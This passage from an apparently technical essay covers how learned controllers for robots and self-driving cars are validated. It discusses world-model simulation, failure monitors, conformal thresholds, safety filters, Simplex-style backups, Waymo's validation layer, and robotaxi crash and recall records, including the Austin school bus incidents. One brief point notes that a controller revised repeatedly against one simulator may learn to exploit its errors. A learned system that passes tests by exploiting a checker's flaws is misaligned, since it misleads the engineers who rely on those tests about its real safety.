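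Physical errors may not be visible in a video. At 30 miles per hour, a car needs about 13 metres to brake to a stop on dry tarmac, assuming a friction coefficient of 0.7, and about 23 metres on a wet road with a coefficient of 0.4. If a world model generates rain but the car brakes as if the road were dry, a test will miss collisions with obstacles between 13 and 23 metres away. DeepMind's video model also made errors in contact between objects, especially small ones, and in one video an extra object appeared from nowhere.

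Realistic dangerous behaviour is hard to learn from recordings because they often contain only typical driving. *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2019) instead models traffic with a theory of how people make decisions under limited information and ability. This can produce behaviour that is missing from the data, but the accuracy of its simulated frequency depends on whether the theory is right.

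For a situation that has never occurred, the assessor has only an upper limit on its frequency. Suppose a fleet has driven 100 million miles without meeting a lorry with mirrored sides, and its cars hit such lorries in half of all simulated encounters. By the rule of three, the fleet could meet up to three of these lorries per 100 million miles, which would cause between 0 and 1.5 crashes over that distance. If every such crash killed one person, the upper figure would exceed the death rate for human drivers. More simulation can make the estimated chance of a crash in each encounter more precise, but it can't narrow the range for how often those encounters happen.

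A weather study illustrates the difference between precision and accuracy. *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators* (Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026) used a diffusion model that generates states of the atmosphere to estimate how often a tropical cyclone would appear near Miami in September. Steering the model towards cyclones made them about ten times as frequent, and importance sampling then corrected for the steering. The corrected frequency agreed with the model's frequency without steering to within two standard errors.

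But the model produced cyclones less often than they appeared in the historical record, and the gap was larger for those that the detection software identified most confidently. Importance sampling had worked as intended, but it could only reproduce the frequencies of the model it sampled from. The researchers found the error because they had decades of weather records to compare with.

Computing a steered sample and its weight also took 33 times as long as computing an ordinary sample, but using 2.25 times as many ordinary samples would have reduced the uncertainty equally. Manshausen and colleagues expect steering to compare better for rarer events and with faster methods.

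They also tested whether a diffusion model gives extreme events a low probability. In March 2022, part of Antarctica was 39°C warmer than normal. A smaller model trained on Antarctic temperatures gave this heatwave a probability typical for the time of year. If a driving world model has the same weakness, its probabilities would be a poor guide for adaptive stress testing, because the search could treat a very rare event as ordinary.

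### Extreme events at the edge of the data

An MIT master's thesis, *Can diffusion models capture extreme event statistics?* (Stamatelopoulos, 2025), suggests that whether a diffusion model can generate realistic extreme events depends on where such events lie in the training data. The model generates new extremes well when they lie in the interior, where it can interpolate between surrounding examples, but inaccurately when they lie on the boundary, where it has to extrapolate. Stamatelopoulos tested this on artificial data with a known distribution, simulated waves, and the paths of particles in turbulence.

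None of these data concern driving, so applying the result to cars is an analogy. An ambulance on a roundabout might lie in the interior if the recordings contain many ambulances and many roundabouts. A flood deeper than any in the data would lie on the boundary. A world model may still generate convincing images of deep water, but its prediction of when the car starts to float deserves less trust.

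The thesis's criterion is useful to an assessor because it can be applied before anyone uses the model. A developer could check whether the recorded events most similar to a simulated one surround it or all lie on one side, for example whether every recorded flood is shallower than the simulated one. This is easy for water depth but hard for a scene with thousands of variables, where the developer has to decide which ones matter.

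Good average performance doesn't rule out errors in the extremes. In *Memory-Conditioned Diffusion Model for Generalized Langevin Dynamics* (2026), a diffusion model imitated a randomly fluctuating physical signal. It reproduced the rate of large bursts closely, but its estimate for values more than five standard deviations above the mean was lower than in the reference data. The uncertainty ranges overlapped slightly, so the difference could be due to chance. A developer who checked only the common bursts would have missed this discrepancy.

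### When the simulator and the controller share blind spots

A world model and a controller may both perform poorly in situations that are rare in their training data. For example, if the recordings contain few people in wheelchairs after dark, the controller may fail to recognise them, and the world model may seldom generate them or may show them more clearly than a real camera would. The controller could then pass the simulated test despite a weakness that causes it to fail on the road.

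How many of the controller's failures a search misses depends on how much the controller's weaknesses overlap with the simulator's. If there are 1,000 kinds of hazard, the controller might mishandle 100 and the simulator might misrepresent 100. If these weaknesses are independent, the simulator will misrepresent about 10 of the hazards that the controller mishandles, and a thorough search can find the other 90. If 80 overlap because both models lack the same data, the search can find only 20. The simulator is equally accurate in both cases, so an assessor can't use its average accuracy to work out how many problems will remain hidden.

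The DeepMind study shows how such overlap could arise. Gemini models wrote captions for Veo's training videos, a Gemini model edited the test scenes, and another filtered the safety scenarios for the Gemini Robotics policies. A hazard that all these models tend to overlook could be missing at every stage. The safety tests did find real problems, so the models don't overlook every hazard, but the researchers didn't measure how much the models' blind spots overlap.

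Training a world model on data from other sources should reduce the risk. The videos used to train Genie 3 probably show many things that Waymo's cars have never recorded, which is a good reason to build on it. They help less with lidar, which Waymo added in further training. The fleet has probably never recorded a lidar scan of an elephant, so the model has to infer one from the scans in its training data.

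The overlap can also grow during development. If engineers repeatedly revise a controller until it passes its tests in one world model, the controller may learn to exploit that model's errors. They should keep a separate simulator for the final test, preferably one built by different people from different data.

### Comparing simulations with real events

Real events are the best check on shared blind spots, because neither model produced them. A developer could compare the simulator with them as follows:

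1. **Set events aside.** The developer keeps some recorded crashes, near misses and ordinary trips out of the training data for both models.
2. **Recreate them.** The world model receives the first few seconds of each recording and the car's recorded actions. The developer compares the rest of the simulated scene with what happened.
3. **Compare the controller's decisions.** The controller processes the real and the simulated sensor data. If it brakes for a pedestrian in one but not in the other, the simulator has changed something that matters, even if the two scenes look alike.
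4. **Compare frequencies.** Over many simulated miles on the same streets, hard braking and near misses should occur about as often as they do in the fleet's logs, both overall and in each kind of weather.
5. **Predict before looking.** Before the fleet enters a new city, the developer records how often the simulator predicts each kind of event, then checks the predictions against the first months of driving.

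A recording shows only what happened after the car's actual decision, so nobody can use it to check a simulated scene in which the car did something else and other people reacted. The fourth step also works much better for hard braking, which is common, than for fatal crashes. A simulator that is accurate for common events could still be wrong about rare ones, as the diffusion model of the fluctuating signal may have been.

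Real operation can also show how much the search missed. Suppose a fleet meets 50 new kinds of hazard in its first year, including floods or blackouts, and the simulator had produced 30 of them beforehand. The simulator missed 40%, but with only 50 cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 55%. The developer has to include hazards the cars handled safely, because engineers will have fixed many of the failures they found in simulation, and a list of crashes alone would consist mostly of hazards the simulator missed.

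## Detecting unfamiliar situations during operation and falling back

Even a thorough search in simulation will miss some hazards that later occur on the road. A machine can still handle them safely if it detects in time that its controller may be wrong, then stops or switches to a simpler controller. The approver then needs evidence that the warning comes early enough and that the fallback works, but no longer needs the main controller to be right every time.

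### From warning to safe state

The escape depends on five things, and it fails if any of them fails:

1. **Monitor.** At every step, a program computes a score that should rise when the controller is about to go wrong.
2. **Threshold.** If the score passes a set level, the monitor raises an alarm.
3. **Decision.** Software or a person chooses a response, such as slowing down, stopping or handing over.
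4. **Fallback.** Another controller, or a fixed manoeuvre, carries out the response.
5. **Safe state.** The machine reaches a condition in which it can remain without endangering anyone. A delivery robot might stand still on the pavement.

The system must detect an unfamiliar situation and fall back before anyone is hurt. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy for a simulated robot arm takes 54 milliseconds to compute a chunk of actions lasting 400 milliseconds, and that the monitor adds only 0.12 milliseconds.

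Suppose a car travelling at 30 miles per hour took camera images at the same rate. If a hazard appeared just after one set of images, the car might lose 0.4 seconds waiting for the next, 0.05 seconds on computation and perhaps 0.15 seconds before the brakes engaged. It would travel 8 metres in that time and another 13 while braking on a dry road. Waiting for a second alarm to confirm the first would increase the total from 21 metres to about 26. How early the monitor's score rises affects this distance far more than the monitor's computing time does.

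### Predicting failure from a model's internal features

A monitor can look for unfamiliar situations or for signs of failure, but an unfamiliar situation does not always lead to failure. π0.5 cleaned kitchens that were absent from its training data, and a monitor that stopped it at every unfamiliar view would have prevented that. Such a monitor would also miss the failures that occur in scenes closely resembling the training data.

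*SAFE* (2025) therefore describes a detector that predicts failure. At each step, a small network takes the numbers from the last layer of a VLA, just before they are converted into an action, and outputs a failure score. In one version, each step adds between 0 and 1 to the score, so that evidence accumulates. The researchers trained this network on runs of several tasks, labelling only whether each run had succeeded, not when it began to go wrong.

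They chose this approach after plotting the internal features of a model called π0-FAST in simulation. Features from failing runs on different tasks gathered in one region, which suggested that a detector might recognise failure in tasks it hadn't trained on.

The table gives the ROC-AUC in percent, which is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing would give 50.

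| Controller and test | Tasks the detector trained on | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, simulation (LIBERO) | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| π0-FAST, simulation (LIBERO) | 90.1 | 80.4 |
| π0, simulation (LIBERO) | 73.5 | 73.3 |
| π0 reproduction, simulation (SimplerEnv) | 89.5 | 84.8 |
| π0-FAST, real robot arm | 86.8 | 64.2 |

On the real arm, the researchers collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each of 13 tasks and kept three tasks out of training. The score of 64.2 on those three tasks was the highest of any method they tried, but it is much closer to guessing than to perfect. They suspect that failures of such varied tasks have less in common. Methods that relied on the model's own uncertainty about its action tokens did little better than guessing.

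The researchers also controlled for run length in the LIBERO simulator, which ends a run as soon as the robot succeeds but lets a failing robot continue until time runs out. A detector could have scored perfectly just by counting seconds, so they compared successful and failed runs of a task over the same length of time.

Labelled failures are hard to collect. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) presents a detector that needs none, because it measures how unusual the model's internal features are and how well successive action chunks agree. *FailureSpot* (2026) aims to identify when a failure begins, using time labels on only 15% of the runs from its training tasks.

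### What conformal prediction guarantees

Someone still has to choose the threshold. Many recent detectors use conformal prediction, which sets it from the scores of earlier runs. Suppose an engineer has 99 successful runs and will accept a false alarm in 5% of successful runs:

1. The engineer notes the highest score in each of the 99 runs and sorts these scores from lowest to highest.
2. The 95th score becomes the threshold.
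3. A new successful run is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking that now includes it.
4. It passes the threshold only if it takes one of the top five places, so the chance of a false alarm is 5%.

This works for any network and any pattern of scores. SAFE uses a version whose threshold changes during the run, because scores normally drift as a task proceeds. The one essential assumption is exchangeability, which means that the new run comes from the same mix of conditions as the earlier ones, so its place in the ranking depends only on chance.

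The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that output random numbers would also satisfy it, but would catch only about 5% of failures. Very low false-alarm rates also require a lot of data. With n successful runs, the lowest rate the method can guarantee is 1/(n + 1), so guaranteeing a rate of one in 100,000 takes about 100,000 successful runs.

### When conditions shift

Exchangeability fails when the machine enters conditions that the calibration runs don't represent. Suppose rain makes the paving shine, which raises the scores until 30 in 100 successful runs exceed the threshold instead of the five the engineer expects. A shift can also lower the scores of failing runs, so the monitor misses more of them. The calibration guarantee is therefore least dependable in the unfamiliar situations where the monitor is most important.

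The SAFE experiments show this effect. On new tasks, the false-alarm rate was close to the promised rate in two of the five settings and higher in the other three.

*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested SAFE under stronger shifts, including clutter, new objects, different lighting and reworded instructions. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a detector catches most failures and most of its alarms are real. For a π0 model on a real robot arm, SAFE scored 0.41 on average over a range of thresholds. Predicting failure every time would have scored as high as 0.73 because more than half of the runs failed. A robot that stopped every time would be useless, but a detector that scores below this baseline has learned little that still holds in the new conditions.

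To address this, Rajaprakash and colleagues recorded extra runs with deliberate changes, such as a distracting toy on the table or a paraphrased command, and used them to train the detector and set its threshold. This raised the score to 0.54. With π0-FAST, the score rose from 0.75 to 0.81, slightly above the 0.77 achieved by always predicting failure. They acknowledge that the formal guarantee still doesn't hold under arbitrary shifts, and that the detector may do worse with changes the extra runs don't cover.

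Podolinsky and colleagues' method, VLA-TuG, looks for a threshold at which the monitor limits false alarms and also catches a required share of failures before they happen. If the calibration runs don't support both targets with 90% confidence, it returns no threshold. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 tests, depending on the target. That outcome is useful because developers learn before deployment that the monitor isn't good enough.

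On familiar tasks, the method met both targets in every test where it returned a threshold. On new tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of such tests, compared with at most 21% for earlier conformal methods. This is a clear improvement, but the targets were lenient, allowing false alarms in 10% to 50% of successful runs.

The researchers also trained the monitor only on the part of each failed run before the failure, reasoning that later images show the failure itself rather than what leads up to it. They measured early detection on a scale where random alarms would score at most about 20 out of 100. On entirely new skills in simulation, VLA-TuG scored 39 and a version of SAFE scored 30. On new tasks with a real robot, they scored 26 and 25, so timely warnings remain hard to get outside simulation.

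### Safety filters that treat uncertainty as danger

An alarm is useful only if the machine can respond to it. A safety filter contains both a monitor and a fallback, and overrides the main controller when the controller's next action looks dangerous. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter that uses a world model to look ahead before each action.

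The filter assigns a safety value V to every state z. Leaving out a discount factor, the rule is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions of V(z′) }

Here ℓ(z) is negative if the state is already a failure, and z′ is the state that follows an action. V is negative if every available action eventually leads to failure. When a block tower has begun to topple but hasn't fallen, ℓ is positive, but V is negative because no action can stop the fall. The filter lets the main controller act as long as V at the next state stays above a small margin. Otherwise it chooses the action that leads to the highest V.

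The filter fails if the world model predicts the future incorrectly. In one example, a simulated car heads for a forbidden area that never appears in the training data. In the world model's prediction, the car jumps to a safe location as it enters that area, so the filter detects no danger.

Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next state. The networks tend to disagree more where they have little data. If they disagree by more than a threshold, the filter treats the imagined state as a failure and steers away from it as it would from a known danger. The researchers set the threshold by conformal prediction. In a test with a simulated car, the filter recognised 95% of unsafe states with the calibrated threshold but 43% when the researchers raised it by 0.3.

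They then gave a simulated robot arm the task of pulling out the middle block of a stack of three so that the top block lands on the bottom one. Each version ran from 1,000 random starting positions:

| | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Filter that ignores uncertainty | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Filter with disagreement between networks | 72% | 20% | 8% |
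| Filter with a cruder measure of uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure also counts randomness that no amount of data would remove. A filter using it prevented slightly more failures than the filter based on disagreement, but the robot often didn't finish the task. The disagreement filter halved the failures and raised the success rate, so it is the better design for this task. A failure in one run out of five is still far above what any safety standard would allow.

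The conformal guarantee limits how often the filter wrongly treats a transition as unfamiliar, but only in situations like those in the training data. Seo and colleagues state that the guarantee doesn't extend to the whole system. They also assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no visual disturbances occur.

### A thousand false alarms for every true one

In these experiments failures are common, but in a well-developed car they are extremely rare, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one moment in 100,000 is dangerous. A monitor detects 95% of dangerous moments and gives a false alarm in 1% of safe ones. Over 10 million moments, the results would be:

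| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous moments (100) | 95 | 5 |
| Safe moments (9,999,900) | about 100,000 | about 9,900,000 |

There are about 1,050 false alarms for each true one. Podolinsky and colleagues give the general formula, which follows from Bayes' rule:

chance that an alarm is real = πβ / (πβ + (1 − π)α)

Here π is the share of moments that are dangerous, β is the detection rate, and α is the false-alarm rate. For half of the alarms to be real, α would have to fall from one in 100 to about one in 105,000. Podolinsky and colleagues could guarantee that 58% to 71% of their alarms were real, but with false-alarm targets of 10% or more, that guarantee is possible only if at least about one run in eight fails.

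If the car checks once a second, a false-alarm rate of 1% means a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Braking hard each time would endanger the traffic behind it. Suppose one in ten dangerous moments injures someone if the car does nothing, and braking always prevents the injury. Braking at every alarm would then reduce injuries only if fewer than about one in 10,500 needless stops injured someone. A gentle response, such as slowing down slightly, could easily meet that condition, so a monitor can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false.

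Waiting for two alarms in a row uses up part of the time budget, and a reflection that causes one false alarm will probably cause the next, because two images taken a moment apart show almost the same scene. If the errors were independent, requiring two alarms would reduce the false-alarm rate to one in 10,000 and detection only to about 90%, leaving 11 false alarms for each true one.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

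Control engineers had to supervise software they couldn't trust long before VLAs. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a simple one serves as a backup. Engineers verify the simple controller and the switch between the two, but not the complex controller. The general approach is called run-time assurance.

The switch has to act while the simple controller can still keep the system safe. Suppose the pavement delivery robot moves at 1.5 metres per second and can brake at 1.5 metres per second squared. It needs 0.75 metres to stop, plus 0.3 metres if the switch and motors take 0.2 seconds to react, plus 0.05 metres for errors in the kerb sensor. The simple controller must therefore take over by the time the kerb is 1.1 metres ahead. At greater distances, the robot can still stop before the kerb whatever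 the generative model commands.

An assessor can check such an argument step by step. It depends on the sensor, the switch and the brakes, which engineers can test by established methods. But the rule needs an exception when the robot has to cross a road, and something then has to decide when it is safe to leave the kerb. That decision requires recognising vehicles and predicting their movements, which is why the maker used a generative model. Simplex works best where engineers can express the danger in a few measurable quantities, such as distance and speed.

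Seo and colleagues' filter has the same structure, with a monitor, a switch and a backup policy. But all the parts that evaluate safety are neural networks, so an assessor can't verify them in the same way.

### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo uses a related design on public roads. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* describes a generative model that proposes trajectories for the car and a separate onboard layer that verifies them. The model also outputs an explicit description of the scene, including objects, their attributes and the road layout. The layer can use this description to check, for example, whether a trajectory passes through another car.

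Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (August 2026) describes an independent layer that checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if the path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls this layer "non-negotiable" for driving at scale without a human.

Unlike the checker in Simplex, this layer is AI-based and, according to Waymo, draws on reinforcement learning and on reasoning inspired by generative AI. That may let it judge situations that a simple rule couldn't, but it also means that the layer needs its own statistical evidence. The layer may also not be fully independent, because the decoder that generates the trajectories also produces signals for validating them. If the sensors or the shared network miss a pedestrian, the car may plan a path through that person and the layer may not reject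 it.

### Two channels that share a cause

Engineers call each of two systems that do the same safety job a channel. If each channel fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each channel's failures have a cause that disables both:

- Shared causes produce 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001 failures per demand.
- Coincidental double failures add 0.0009 × 0.0009 = 0.0000008.
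- The total is about 0.0001, or one in 10,000.

| Share of failures with a common cause | Both channels fail |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 10,000 |
| 50% | about 1 in 2,000 |

If the channels share a tenth of their failures, adding a third channel that can fail from the same cause would still leave about one failure in 10,000 demands. Removing half of the shared causes would nearly double the number of demands between failures.

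A detector like SAFE is a poor second channel by this standard, because it gets all its information from the model it monitors. If a camera's images don't show a cyclist, neither do the features computed from them. Different policies failed in the same cluttered scenes, so using a different network isn't enough either. Waymo's combination of sensors addresses the problem more directly, because radar works in heavy rain and fog that obscure a camera's view. But the software can still misunderstand what a police officer wants, even when all three types of sensor work perfectly.

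### The dispute over end-to-end driving

An end-to-end driving system uses one neural network to turn raw sensor data into steering commands or a path for the car. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies that take this approach.

Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios that Waymo had tried pure end-to-end systems and that they "are not able to meet our safety bar". He argues that even the best models hallucinate, that a car can't start again after a bad output, and that people can't easily see how these systems reach their decisions. Axios points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, because it has the longest record.

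In CBS News' *Uber robotaxis hit London's streets, but with humans still behind the wheel*, Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, says the company trains its model on millions of hours of driving around the world so it can understand and make decisions in unfamiliar, unmapped places. He says the cars have driven in more than 500 cities. When a CBS crew took a ride in London, the car got stuck in a narrow passage and the supervisor on board had to drive.

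Tesla's main argument is that people can't write good driving down as rules. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in October 2025 that human values are easier to learn from data than to put into code, and that the boundary between perception and planning modules is hard to define. If he is right, a checker built on explicit rules could reject good manoeuvres, such as briefly crossing a solid line to pass a fallen tree.

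The technical disagreement is narrower than it sounds. Waymo also trains its model end to end, with corrections passing through all its components, and another company could put a separate checker behind an end-to-end network. Waymo insists on an explicit description of the scene and a layer that can reject the planned path.

Wayve's driving in 500 cities is good evidence that its model can handle new places, while Thirumalai is concerned with reliability, so both could be right. Thirumalai's reasoning about unchecked errors is sound in principle, but neither of Waymo's posts reports how often Waymo's layer blocks a path, how often it is right to do so, or how many bad paths it lets through. The layer doesn't prevent every mistake. Auto Express' *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* reports that California banned Waymo's cars from its freeways in November 2026 after incidents that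 included three of them entering a construction zone.

A developer could test such a layer by replaying recorded and simulated scenes with the layer on and off. The developer could then count the collisions it prevents, the collisions it causes, and the collisions that remain because the model and the layer made the same mistake.

### Help from a remote human

A self-driving car that can't interpret a scene can request remote assistance. It sends a person camera images and usually a question, such as whether a lane is closed. The person answers or suggests a route, and the car still does the driving. Remote driving, in which a person steers over the network, depends much more on a fast and stable connection.

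Remote assistance is too slow for imminent danger. A car at 30 miles per hour travels 67 metres in the five seconds a helper might need to understand the images and answer. The car therefore has to reach a safe state by itself, or already be in one, before the helper gets it moving again. As the Austin school bus case showed, a wrong answer from the helper can lead a car that had stopped correctly to drive on, so a safety case has to include the helper's error rate as well as the car's.

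It also has to show that there will be enough helpers. If each of 3,000 cars asks one question an hour and each answer takes a minute, an average of 50 people will be busy at any time. If a power cut switched off a city's traffic lights and all the cars asked at once, those 50 people would need an hour to reach the last car. Staffing based on the average would therefore be too low when a single event causes many cars to need help at the same time.

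### When stopping is dangerous

Whether a car can stop safely depends on where it is. A motorway lane, a fire station exit and a level crossing can all be bad places to stop. An aircraft can't stop in the air. Standards for automated driving use the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, but the car still has to reach that state safely.

On a motorway at 65 miles per hour, a car that takes 15 seconds to reach the hard shoulder covers more than 400 metres. The alarm has cast doubt on the main controller, so a fallback has to steer the car through traffic during that time. It must be able to drive competently on its own, with working sensors, power and brakes. A developer can make this easier by keeping an escape available, for instance by not letting the car enter a level crossing until there is room on the far side.

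An assessor can combine these considerations into one estimate:

dangerous events per hour = d × [m + (1 − m)b] + f × h

Here d is the rate of dangerous errors by the main controller, m is the share of those errors that the monitor misses or detects too late, and b is the chance that the fallback fails when needed. The monitor raises false alarms at rate f, and each needless fallback has a chance h of causing a dangerous event.

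Suppose a delivery robot's model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 hours, and both m and b are 0.5%. About one error per million hours then goes uncorrected. If the monitor also gives a false alarm every ten hours, and one needless stop in 100,000 leaves the robot in the path of a car, these stops add another dangerous event per million hours. If lowering the threshold halved the number of missed errors but doubled the number of false alarms, the total would rise from about 2 to about 2.75 dangerous events per million hours.

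## Reading the record of robotaxis

Robotaxis have produced the largest public record of how learned controllers perform on the road with their monitors, fallbacks and remote helpers in place. On average, Waymo's cars crash far less often than human drivers. But the cars have repeatedly mishandled a few rare situations, in one case even after Waymo issued a fix.

### Fewer crashes on average

On its safety hub, Waymo compares its 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026, with what average human drivers would have done over the same distance in the same cities:

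| Crashes that led to | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference | Crashes avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 841 |
| An airbag opening in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% | 357 |
| A serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% | 55 |

The counts include crashes that other people caused. The reduction varies by type of crash. At intersections, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 404. For rear-end crashes, which make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169.

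Waymo's researchers calculate the human figures in four steps:

1. They take police crash records and traffic estimates for the counties where Waymo operates. They keep only passenger vehicles on the kinds of road its cars use, and leave out freeways.
2. They count crashed vehicles, because the mileage estimates include every vehicle in a collision. US drivers had 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing Waymo's cars with the lower figure would make them look much worse than they are.
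3. For the "any injury" figure only, they correct for the 32% of injury crashes that, by NHTSA's estimate, nobody reports to the police.
4. They give more weight to the districts where Waymo drives most, because dense areas usually have more crashes per mile.

The result doesn't depend on the correction for unreported crashes. Without it, the human injury rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. The benchmark doesn't account for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night. This could bias the comparison in either direction, depending on when Waymo's cars drive.

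The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US car insurers fund, made its own comparison. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions of crashes that companies had reported to NHTSA and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer of these police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas and years. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* instead gives roughly 65% and dates the result to last year.

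IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) bases its finding on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles. The cars had 76% fewer crashes than human drivers in Phoenix, 71% fewer in Los Angeles, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Their rate of injury crashes was 81% lower than human drivers', close to Waymo's own figure of 82%.

The two analyses agree despite using different benchmarks and covering different periods, which is reassuring. They are still not fully independent, because both start from Waymo's crash reports and mileage. The IIHS method probably favours human drivers slightly, because it counts every Waymo crash that seemed serious enough to report but only the human crashes that people reported.

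Teoh and colleagues also found that Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Other drivers therefore probably cause most of Waymo's remaining rear-end crashes, although a car can provoke one by braking needlessly.

### What the miles say about deaths

Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths because it says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. It counts fatal crashes together with those that cause serious injuries. The published reduction implies about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. The upper limit at 95% confidence is about 8 crashes, which is still 87% below the human figure. This is strong evidence of a reduction in fatal and serious-injury crashes combined.

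Waymo's record is weak evidence about deaths alone, because even with no deaths, the distance driven would fall just short of RAND's threshold of 275 million miles. If each of Waymo's three crashes had killed one person, its cars would only match the national death rate.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its own software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid many human mistakes. But human drivers' crashes include no mistakes that only a machine would make, such as driving off because the software wrongly judged that the car didn't need to wait for a school bus.

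### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus showing its stop signals, and stay stopped. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars often stopped and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted, attributes this to a software release dated 20 August that changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. The software is designed not to hold up priority vehicles, including buses. After the release, it sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstacle to the bus, and moved the car out of the bus's way.

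The feature that avoids blocking priority vehicles was older and hadn't caused this behaviour before. A change to the predictions had altered the effect of a rule elsewhere in the software, although no single part had broken.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and traced the first known case to 22 September. It decided on a fix on 30 October and installed it on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall, formally registering a defect it had already tried to correct.

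The school district asked Waymo in a letter on 20 November to keep its cars off the road when school buses were running. The letter listed 19 incidents, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. Five of them happened after 5 November, when Waymo had told the district the updates were in place, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. These five don't prove the fix failed, because some cars ran the old software until 17 November.

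That explanation doesn't apply to later incidents. In early December, Waymo brought two cars to a four-hour test with seven of the district's buses. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and on 12 January, which brought the total to 24. Waymo said its performance had improved materially since the update.

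The incident on 12 January had a different cause, a wrong answer from a remote assistant. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal crash investigators, adds that the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Four cars with human drivers passed the bus before the Waymo did, and another followed it. The recall had addressed the software's decision to move out of the way, so it couldn't have prevented this incident. An operator that counts only incidents with the cause it has fixed could report success while children still face the same danger from another cause.

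NHTSA began investigating Waymo again in November 2026, over school bus safety violations. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed its software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), a blog post, notes that the total number of incidents isn't public and that Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

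The fix clearly didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The defective release was in wide use for about two months, and the period since then is much longer. If there were 20 incidents in the 8 weeks before the fix and 30 in the 40 weeks after it, for example, the rate would have fallen from 2.5 a week to 0.75.

Waymo also says that its cars do better around school buses than human drivers. Austin's cameras recorded more than 7,000 violations by all vehicles over the same months, so Waymo's 24 were about one in 300. An assistant police chief told Fox 7 Austin that about 98% of people who received one citation that semester didn't receive a second. Comparing Waymo with those people is unfair in one way, because a fleet meets far more buses than any one person. But all of Waymo's cars run the same software, so it is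 reasonable to expect the company to correct the behaviour of all of them after the first citation.

Nobody outside Waymo can settle how its cars compare with human drivers, because that requires knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered in Austin. Waymo's figure of thousands of encounters a week is for its whole fleet, so it can't be used to calculate a rate from the district's 24 violations, which were all in Austin.

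The recall report doesn't attribute the failure to a generative model. Slides by Tsui list predictions of other road users among the outputs of Waymo's generative decoder, but they date from 2026 and don't mention the failure, so linking the decoder to the failure would be a guess.

### Power cuts, floods and emergency scenes

During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, hundreds of Waymo cars stopped abruptly and caused gridlock, according to School Transportation News' *Autonomous Vehicle Implications*. Waymo later said that its cars treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes send a confirmation request to a remote assistant. The cars crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dead lights on the Saturday of the outage, but they sent so many requests at once that replies came late, and some cars blocked the road while they waited.

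A test of one car at one dead traffic light would have missed this problem, because the delay came from the number of cars requesting human checks. Waymo said it would give its software information about outages so that the cars could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but it also removes some human checks. Only another large outage will show whether the change works.

Engadget lists several other recalls. Waymo recalled its software after several cars drove into flooded streets, and again because cars had entered closed roads and construction zones. In July 2026 Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, recalled over a hundred vehicles that might not recognise smoke, after one drove into an active emergency scene.

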